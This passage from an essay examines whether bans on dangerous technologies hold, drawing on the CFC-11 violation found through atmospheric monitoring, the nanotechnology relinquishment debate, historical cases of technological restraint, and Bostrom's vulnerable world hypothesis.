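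The convention has nevertheless had some success. CBW Events (2026), in an earlier report on the August session, points out that biological weapons did not spread as widely over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the convention, because many governments probably never wanted weapons that were unreliable and widely reviled. But the convention strengthened the revulsion, and it obliged the Soviet Union to hide its programme behind a civilian front. It has been weakest against a powerful government that wanted the weapons and could keep outsiders away, and it was not designed to stop an individual who wants to cause mass harm.

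### A violation in the air

CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. When these gases reach the stratosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

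Members report their own production of CFC-11, and the reported world total was close to zero from 2006. The protocol has no inspectors to check this, but measurements of the air provide an independent record. The gas mixes around the world and stays in the air for more than 50 years on average, so a few remote stations can measure the total. Natural processes remove a little under 2% of it each year. If the amount in the air falls more slowly than that, emissions must be replacing some of what is lost. Some emissions are lawful, because old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11. Scientists call the CFC-11 held in these products the *bank*. With no new production, the bank gradually empties and emissions should fall.

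After 2012 emissions rose instead. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration had fallen by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13%. (The ranges here are one standard deviation, which means that the true figure has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying inside them.)

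Winds complicate this calculation, because a change in stratospheric circulation can alter how quickly CFC-11 disappears. Using more detailed models of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues found that this might have inflated the apparent increase by as much as half, but could not explain all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, as one would expect if emissions had risen in the north, where most industry is. Autumn winds bring polluted air from Asia to the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. From 2013, samples there with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases common in eastern Asia, which had not been true before.

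Old foam was unlikely to explain the rise, because the share of the bank that leaked each year would have had to double within 15 years. Demolition of old buildings might release some gas, but it should have begun in rich countries such as the United States, where emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### From Hawaii to Shandong

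Mauna Loa is too far from Asia for its measurements to show which province the emissions came from. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which frequently receive air from China, and ran weather models to work out where each plume had come from. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, published by Dialogue Earth, explains the method. Eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

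The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had reached a similar conclusion by sending investigators to China in 2018. They found that makers of insulating foam were widely using CFC-11, as EIA recounts in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Traders and factory owners told them it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government denied that China was the main source of the increase, according to the trade magazine CHEManager, but it inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. The inspectors found only very small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied, according to the science news service idw.

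Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26 ± 9%, from 2018 to 2019. That left emissions at 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes a year, close to the 2008–2012 average of 56,000. The drop is more certain than the total because uncertainty about how long the gas survives in the air affects every year's estimate in much the same way. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the decline from the 2014–2017 average, and the telltale pattern at Mauna Loa disappeared in 2019.

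Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. The pandemic cannot explain it, because emissions had returned to normal before the end of 2019. But discovery may not explain all of the fall. Eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 began to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before anyone published the evidence against them.

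The 2022 international assessment found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, according to a summary by NOAA, the American agency whose scientists led the global work. Nobody has identified the remaining sources, because few monitoring stations are close enough to other possible producers. The total amount of illegal production is even less certain, because air samples detect only the gas that has escaped, and most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. The 2021 paper estimates that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and that it added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank. That gas will leak out for decades, though the likely damage to the ozone layer is small.

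A legal exemption may do more harm. The protocol doesn't limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, or raw material, for other chemicals (Reimann et al., 2026). Negotiators had assumed that only about 0.5% of this feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Instead, its use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's report on the research, *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

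Detection may also get worse. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing as monitoring stations closed, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Successful bans are vulnerable to this because governments see less reason to pay to monitor a problem that seems to be over.

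### Making a treaty enforce itself

Air sampling revealed the violation, but it doesn't explain why nearly every country had joined the protocol or why the Chinese government chose to act against its own factories. The economist Scott Barrett explained such choices in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*. Its membership is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

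A simplified version of his model shows how demanding this is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all 100 cut, each gains 96.5, but a country that cuts alone loses 2.5. Suppose also that the members of a treaty cut emissions only when they gain from doing so as a group. Three members would each pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would not cut. Four would each gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and it would lose its 0.5, so all four stay. A fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would keep cutting and it would get a benefit of 4 at no cost instead of a net gain of 1.5. The treaty therefore stops at four countries, even though all 100 would gain far more if every country cut.

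Trade measures change this result. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading CFCs, and certain products that contain them, with non-members. Suppose the lost trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1 for each member, and members keep making their cuts no matter who else leaves. Joining still lowers a country's payoff by a net 2.5, but staying out of a treaty with 30 members lowers it by 3, so the country joins. The turning point is 25 members, below which countries prefer to stay out and above which each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The prisoner's dilemma has become something like a stag hunt, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. To get past the turning point, the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

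Payments and substitutes make joining cheaper. In 1990 rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the banned chemicals. Chemical companies developed affordable replacements for most uses. If the cost of cutting in the example falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the turning point falls from 25 members to five. If it falls below 1, a country gains by cutting even when nobody else does. The United States was in roughly that position. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if the country acted alone, cutting CFC use would cost it about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths.

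The protocol's members have used penalties and payments together. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports, donors paid to close its CFC factories, and Russian production ended in 2000.

The Biological Weapons Convention has nothing comparable. It promises members help with peaceful biology, but a country outside it faces no general trade penalty, and any compensation for closing a weapons programme depends on voluntary donations. Some members want to use the current talks to limit restrictions on trade. One of the groups negotiating in Geneva in August 2026 dealt with "unilateral coercive measures" and restrictions on transfers, according to CBW Events.

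Barrett's theory explains participation in the Montreal Protocol better than it explains the end of the CFC-11 episode. Nobody imposed trade sanctions on China in 2018. The Chinese government probably acted because the Multilateral Fund had paid for its phase-out, its manufacturers sold refrigerators worldwide and the evidence was embarrassing. The violators were private firms trying to save money, so the government could also stop them without giving up anything it valued. The Soviet government, by contrast, was itself the violator. A clear trace in the air over Leningrad would have given other governments stronger evidence, but Moscow would still have had to decide to stop.

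### A gas with no military use

CFC-11 gave nobody a military advantage, so its history is largely a poor guide to the incentives to break a ban on a technology that might. A foam maker who cheated saved a little money on each batch, but a government that expects a weapon to decide a war may value it so highly that no trade penalty could outweigh the gain. The gain from cheating on a weapons ban also increases when rivals comply, because the cheat is then the only one with the weapon. The two cases also differ in how much harm a delay can do. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage to the ozone layer, while several years of undetected work on a decisive weapon could use up all the time available to respond.

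A weapon's actual military value does not alone determine whether a ban holds, though, because governments act on the advantage they believe it offers. American officials gave up biological weapons without a treaty because they thought the weapons added so little, while Soviet officials broke a treaty to have them. A government may believe in the advantage because it suspects a rival of seeking the same weapon. Better verification could have reduced that suspicion, however useful the weapons really were.

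The objection is weaker against remote measurement, which works just as well on military technology that leaves a trace. In September 1949 an American aircraft sampling the air over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, days after the test and before any announcement. A biological laboratory, however, may release nothing that a distant instrument can detect. Large data centres fall in between, because they use a lot of power but an outside observer cannot see what they are computing.

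The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is an example of trade measures used against weapons. It provides for inspections and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly to protect their exports. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, kept some of its capability, and international investigators found that its forces used chemical weapons again during the civil war. Trade penalties helped persuade governments that had little use for the weapons to join, but they did not restrain the Syrian government when it was fighting for its survival.

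## Nanotechnology: would a ban stop only the careful?

Governments banned chemical and biological weapons that armies already had, but they can also ban a technology before anyone has built it. People argued for years over such a ban on *molecular manufacturing*, which means building objects by putting individual molecules in place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), where he predicted that it would make goods cheap and abundant and let doctors repair human cells. He also thought that it could destroy life on Earth, and that trying to ban it would make the danger worse.

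### Machines that copy themselves

Most factories cut, cast or mould material in lumps that contain vast numbers of atoms. Living cells instead join small molecules into larger ones. Drexler imagined doing the same with *assemblers*, programmable machines about the size of a bacterium. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) describes them picking up atoms with sticky arms and plugging them together, somewhat like Lego bricks. Unlike cells, they could work with materials such as diamond. A single assembler could build very little, so in Drexler's 1986 version assemblers would also build copies of themselves.

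Suppose an assembler weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself once an hour for as long as it has materials and energy. After two days the copies would together weigh about 280 grams, and after three days about 4,700 tonnes. A version that could feed on plants and soil might do enormous damage before anyone worked out how to stop it. People later called this scenario "grey goo".

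Drexler thought that careful builders could avoid accidents. They could limit an assembler to a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Theft and deliberate misuse worried him more, because they involve intelligent opponents. He also expected dangerous replicators to be much easier to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Even if responsible people led the field, there would be a dangerous period when people could build these replicators but could not yet defend against them.

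### Why Drexler rejected a ban

Drexler argued that if individual scientists refused to do the research, others would carry on, and if the democracies banned it at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. He regarded such a ban as worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because a state with advanced nanotechnology might be able to seize and rule other countries, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

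A worldwide ban with inspections seemed more promising to Drexler, but he doubted that negotiators could agree on what to forbid. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which distinguish the work from other industry. But ordinary biochemistry leads to molecular manufacturing in small steps, each with its own medical, military or economic benefits, so there is no obvious place to stop. Inspectors would also struggle to find microscopic machines. Drexler therefore expected a ban to be unstable and unenforceable. One power could try to impose it by force, but it would have to conquer countries with nuclear weapons, and the rest of the world would then have to trust the conqueror to restrain itself and keep watch forever.

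He did favour buying time. The leading developers could distribute assemblers that made only approved products, confine experiments to tiny sealed laboratories that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, and erase the records of how they had built the first machines. He thought rivals would eventually succeed anyway, because only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely, and he considered such policing about as dangerous as the technology itself. He hoped developers would use the delay to build "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs.

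But his own plan also depends on holding rivals back. He expected the leader to gain an overwhelming military advantage and probably use it to stop opponents from catching up. The shields would then face only what someone could build in secret. He rejected conquest as a way to enforce a ban, but his shields would be most reliable if one power had already suppressed its competitors.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

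Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion in an article for *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike uranium, which has to be mined, knowledge can be copied freely, so a small group might eventually do what once required a government. He didn't trust Drexler's shields because they might malfunction and attack the living things they were meant to protect. The only realistic alternative he saw was *relinquishment*, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

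Joy admitted this would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to visit commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new ways to protect their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. It is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union enlarged its own programme soon afterwards, but Joy's explanation of the decision contains a good argument. He says American officials realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to duplicate, so terrorists and poorer states could benefit from American research. If careful developers do most of the inventing, stopping them also leaves reckless ones with less to copy.

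### The case that a ban would backfire

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to these dangers, accepted that some relinquishment was necessary but disagreed with him about how much. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller components across all of industry, pursued by countless projects with different aims. He thought abandoning the whole field would push it underground and leave dangerous expertise only to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

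Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would give up only machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, following a guideline proposed by Drexler's Foresight Institute. They might also adopt a design in which a machine must get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not reproduce if it escaped. For everything else he relied on regulation, surveillance and technical defences. He took some comfort from the record of computer viruses, estimating that their harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But users can tolerate a defence that misses some viruses because they can usually repair the damage, whereas missing one self-copying machine that consumes living things might be fatal. Kurzweil replied that people would take a lethal threat much more seriously.

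In 2003 the campaign group ETC asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) replied that trying to shut down molecular nanotechnology worldwide would drive research underground and might create an unstable black market. The press release offered no evidence for this prediction. It also described ETC as recommending a halt to commercial production, which is narrower than the worldwide shutdown it warned about.

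In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle assume that attempts to block the research will fail and will mostly slow responsible groups working on defences. Someone therefore builds the weapon anyway, and the world has weaker defences against it than it would have had without the ban. Freitas and Merkle concede that a completely effective ban might avoid the danger, but they don't think anyone could stop every group for all time.

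### Which delay is longer?

The argument depends mostly on the premise about defences. If a ban delays everyone equally before it fails, it doesn't reduce safety, and it gives people more time to prepare.

Suppose that without a ban, a reckless group would build the weapon in year 20 and responsible groups would finish a defence in year 25, leaving five years of exposure. If a ban delays the weapon by two years and the defence by ten, the exposure lasts 13 years, from year 22 to year 35. Freitas and Merkle fear this outcome. But if the ban delays the weapon by 12 years and the defence by ten, the exposure lasts only three years, from year 32 to year 35, so the ban makes the world safer even though the reckless group still builds the weapon.

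Even if a failed ban would mean 13 years of exposure, compared with five without a ban, the ban would reduce the expected exposure if it had more than about a 62% chance of holding permanently. Drexler, Freitas and Merkle would all put the chance far lower.

Which delay is longer probably depends on who the reckless people are. A hostile state can train its own scientists and fund its own laboratories, so a ban that it ignores may barely slow it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example. A terrorist group can't do decades of basic research itself, so it has to rely on published results, equipment from ordinary suppliers and university-trained people. Closing down open research would probably slow such a group more than anyone. Kurzweil's warning therefore applies less to terrorists, his own example, than to governments.

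Freitas and Merkle also assume that a defence can work, citing Freitas's finding that defences against self-copying machines should be feasible but would take significant effort. Joy thought that any such shield would be too dangerous to use. If he was right, the ban would not delay any useful defence, and every extra year before the weapon arrived would be a gain.

Freitas and Merkle support their case with an example from Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds says this is why German missiles later fell on London rather than British missiles on Germany. The example is weak because the law came almost 70 years before the missiles and didn't prevent the British government from funding a large rocket programme, as the German army did.

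A ban could exempt defensive research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from offensive research, which is also the difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban without that exemption would be easier to check, but it would stop the defenders as well.

Freitas and Merkle end up supporting a ban on the most dangerous systems, with regulation for the safer ones. They quote Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix, who wrote in 2004 that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. A ban that narrow might be fairly stable, because grey goo has almost no military or commercial value and few governments would want to cheat. But it would be hard to enforce against a blackmailer or a vandal, and governments could still use molecular manufacturing for more conventional weapons, which Drexler had come to consider the larger problem.

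### If it can exist, will someone build it?

The claim that a ban would fail often rests on the belief that someone will eventually build whatever is possible. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied this belief to machines more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected progress to continue even if every government were terrified of such machines. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic benefits that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

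Vinge's argument works best when a developer expects to benefit from winning. If every government believed that the machine would destroy its maker, being first would be no advantage, and the race would be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. His conclusion is more plausible if governments disagree about the danger, or if the early steps are profitable and only the last one is deadly. He was writing about automation, where the early steps are clearly profitable.

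Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is more qualified. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. "Eventually" sets no date, so a ban that held for 300 years would not contradict the conjecture. The proviso matters even more, because it excludes a permanent worldwide halt. Someone who cites the conjecture against such a halt has to show separately why the halt would fail.

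According to Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, when a country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept growing until they were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Tokugawa Japan is a partial example. It restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians dispute how strictly, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. But Bostrom notes that this pressure would disappear in a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could therefore make a bad policy permanent as easily as a good one.

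### Technologies that people left alone

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked promising. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Some of Maas's cases involve fear of the consequences, and others involve cost, bureaucratic rivalry or neglect.

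In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues from similar cases that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people held back over safety or ethics. One of her examples shows that such restraint is possible but can be deadly. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

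In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. There is little sign that anyone used the intervening months to get ahead in secret. It helped that the halt was short and few laboratories could do the work.

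Restraint on altering human embryos has lasted longer. As Grace notes, countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even without an explicit worldwide agreement to abstain. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, his own government imprisoned him. However, a country seeking an advantage from such children would have to wait about 20 years for them to grow up, so its rivals would have plenty of time to respond.

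The United States also worked on a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered ramjet engine, which would have spread radioactive material as it flew. It tested engines in the Nevada desert and cancelled the project in 1964. Maas attributes this and similar decisions to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments, but ballistic missiles could already do the job better. American restraint lasted for decades, but it didn't prevent Russia from announcing a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and then testing it.

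### Counting what nobody built

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. Historians write about weapons that armies used and treaties that collapsed, while cancelled designs end up in footnotes or secret files. Suppose governments consider 100 weapons, build 60 and abandon 40, and 30 of the abandoned projects leave no public record. A historian would find only 70 projects and conclude that governments built 86% of the weapons they considered, when the true figure was 60%. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked, so they don't count the decision to stop as restraint.

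A search for abandoned technologies can also overstate restraint, because it will turn up many that were useless, too expensive or worse than an alternative. Grace wonders whether biological and chemical weapons belong on her list or "just aren't useful". A project that looks abandoned may also only be dormant, as the nuclear-powered missile was. Maas's list can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many technologies people have seriously considered.

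It is even weaker evidence about a technology that governments expect to decide a war. The closest cases are the abandoned nuclear programmes, but many of those states had American protection or faced pressure from Washington, and none was giving up a lead over every rival. Maas observes that states have found it easier to stop projects that had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI, and Maas does not claim that restraint on advanced AI would be easy, or even wise. The conditions were also weak for nanotechnology as Drexler described it, because each small step towards it would be useful.

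Grace answers this kind of pessimism by arguing that people too often treat a limited pressure as irresistible. They dismiss a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, or a rule if it can't stop every project. She doesn't claim to know which measures would help.

### The ban that nobody needed

Drexler later changed his design. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he wrote that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead proposed nanofactories, machines of desktop size or larger that would assemble products from simple chemicals. Their internal parts could not survive or reproduce outdoors.

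The United States launched a large National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, but according to Drexler its founders deliberately spent nothing on molecular manufacturing, because they didn't want the public to associate their work with runaway robots. Drexler is not a neutral source, since he was the person they were avoiding. Scientists also doubted the technology, and the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley called it impossible. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform but couldn't predict it with confidence, and it recommended experiments. Open Philanthropy (2015) notes that the word "nanotechnology" by then often referred to work on materials and small devices that was largely unrelated to molecular manufacturing.

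Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory of the kind Drexler described, and no government has banned them, so Freitas and Merkle's prediction that a ban would fail and leave the field to the reckless is untested. The closest thing to a test was the period when American funders avoided the subject. No secret programme is known to have overtaken them, but that is weak evidence against the prediction, because the technology may have been too difficult for anyone.

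## Bostrom's easily made bomb: when anyone could break the ban

Technical difficulty may be the main reason nobody has built an assembler and no terrorist has an atomic bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a weapon that is easy to make and works out what would happen to a ban on it.

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard instead realises that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way.

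As far as anyone knows, physics rules this out. But the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as electricity. The expense comes from the only known ways of releasing that energy all at once. Nobody in 1933 could have been sure there was no easier way.

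### Secrecy, closure and confiscation

Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret. He could ask other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, as he did in reality with some success. If he didn't tell them why, few would agree, but each one he told would also know how to make the bomb. With ordinary progress in physics, any inventive student would soon be able to work out the idea.

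Suppose that he and Albert Einstein then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government couldn't explain the ban without giving away the secret, so it would struggle to defend the ban in Congress or in court. It would have to close every university physics department. The physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what was so dangerous, some would work it out, and a few would tell colleagues to show that they knew. Spies would carry the secret abroad, where scientists might already have discovered it.

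Someone might also publish it with good intentions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. When many people share a goal and any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting. Suppose 100 physicists know the secret and all want to protect the public, but each has an independent 3% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that the secret comes out, even though nearly all of them think it shouldn't.

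In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the US Department of Energy had gone to court to stop it. Its writer, Howard Morland, believed that official secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. If people who know such a secret agree to reveal it only when most of the others would approve, one person's misjudgment is less likely to release it, but the agreement doesn't restrain a spy or someone who wants to show off.

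Once people knew how to make the bomb, governments would have to ban the materials. They couldn't abolish metal, but they could forbid glassmaking and confiscate windows. Even then, broken glass would lie around for decades, and some people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under a government that raided homes, paid informers and perhaps executed anyone it caught with the forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, governments would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build them any more. If people later relearned how to make glass and generate electricity, they could make the bomb again.

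Almost everyone would want this ban to succeed, but it fails because it is unenforceable. The inspectors proposed in 1946 would have taken an illegal uranium mine as a warning, but inspectors would learn nothing from someone buying a battery.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent it.

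The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

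The *semi-anarchic default condition* is a world order with three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
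3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that people have made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball, so the average invention must be extremely safe. But the essay also calculates that if each batch of 100,000 inventions had a 99.993% chance of being harmless, and people were making 3 billion a year by 2200, they would have only about a 12% chance of getting through that year. This assumes that an invention in 2200 is as risky as one today, which nobody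 knows.

A civilisation could also go a long time without suspecting that a black ball was within its reach. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Magnesium, however, burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use its oxygen. The inhabitants would be safe only until they learned enough chemistry, because a chemist who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that swept across the planet.

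### One person in a million

The easily made bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will probably use it to devastate civilisation. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

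The danger depends heavily on how many people have the ability. Let N be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and q the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose each person with the ability has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year. If 10,000 people have the ability, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 1%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. A technique that spreads from a few specialised laboratories to a million graduates can therefore turn a small risk into a probable disaster, even if nobody becomes more malicious. The risk would be higher if attackers imitated one another, because one attack would make others more likely.

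Almost anyone could make the glass-and-battery bomb. If one person in a million were willing to use it, a world of 8 billion people would contain about 8,000 potential attackers. A few hundred of them, acting separately, could destroy enough cities to devastate civilisation.

Threats of punishment would not stop these people, because someone who is ready to die has little to lose. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught, so the police would have to intercept them beforehand. Suppose 8,000 people a year tried to release a pathogen that would kill billions if released even once. To keep the yearly chance of a release to about 1%, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000.

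### When governments are the danger

A technology that only great powers can build may be just as dangerous if it gives them a strong reason to use it. Bostrom calls this a type-2a vulnerability, and his example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because they kept missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever attacked first would have destroyed the other side and survived more or less unharmed. In a crisis, each government might then have attacked only because it feared the other was about to.

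In this scenario, mass destruction could happen even if no government wanted it. A treaty against striking first would be unstable, because each party would have the strongest reason to break it when it trusted the other least.

Governments can also feel driven to take a risk that they would all prefer to avoid. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it wouldn't. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 that American scientists had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom imagines that the wartime calculation had instead shown a 1% chance of ending all life, and that proving the bomb safe would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they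 might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He notes that the leading developer in a race to build superintelligence could likewise have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

His other two types don't depend on malice or on a few powerful governments. In a type-2b vulnerability, huge numbers of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the combined effect is disastrous. This could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In a type-0 vulnerability, well-coordinated and reasonably careful people use a technology they believe is worth the risk, and they are disastrously wrong.

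### Four ways to stabilise the world

A period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the dangerous technique. For the easy bomb, it ends when people can affordably prevent explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they can no longer cause the explosions. Even a collapse of industry might not end it if finished bombs survived. If no protection is possible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

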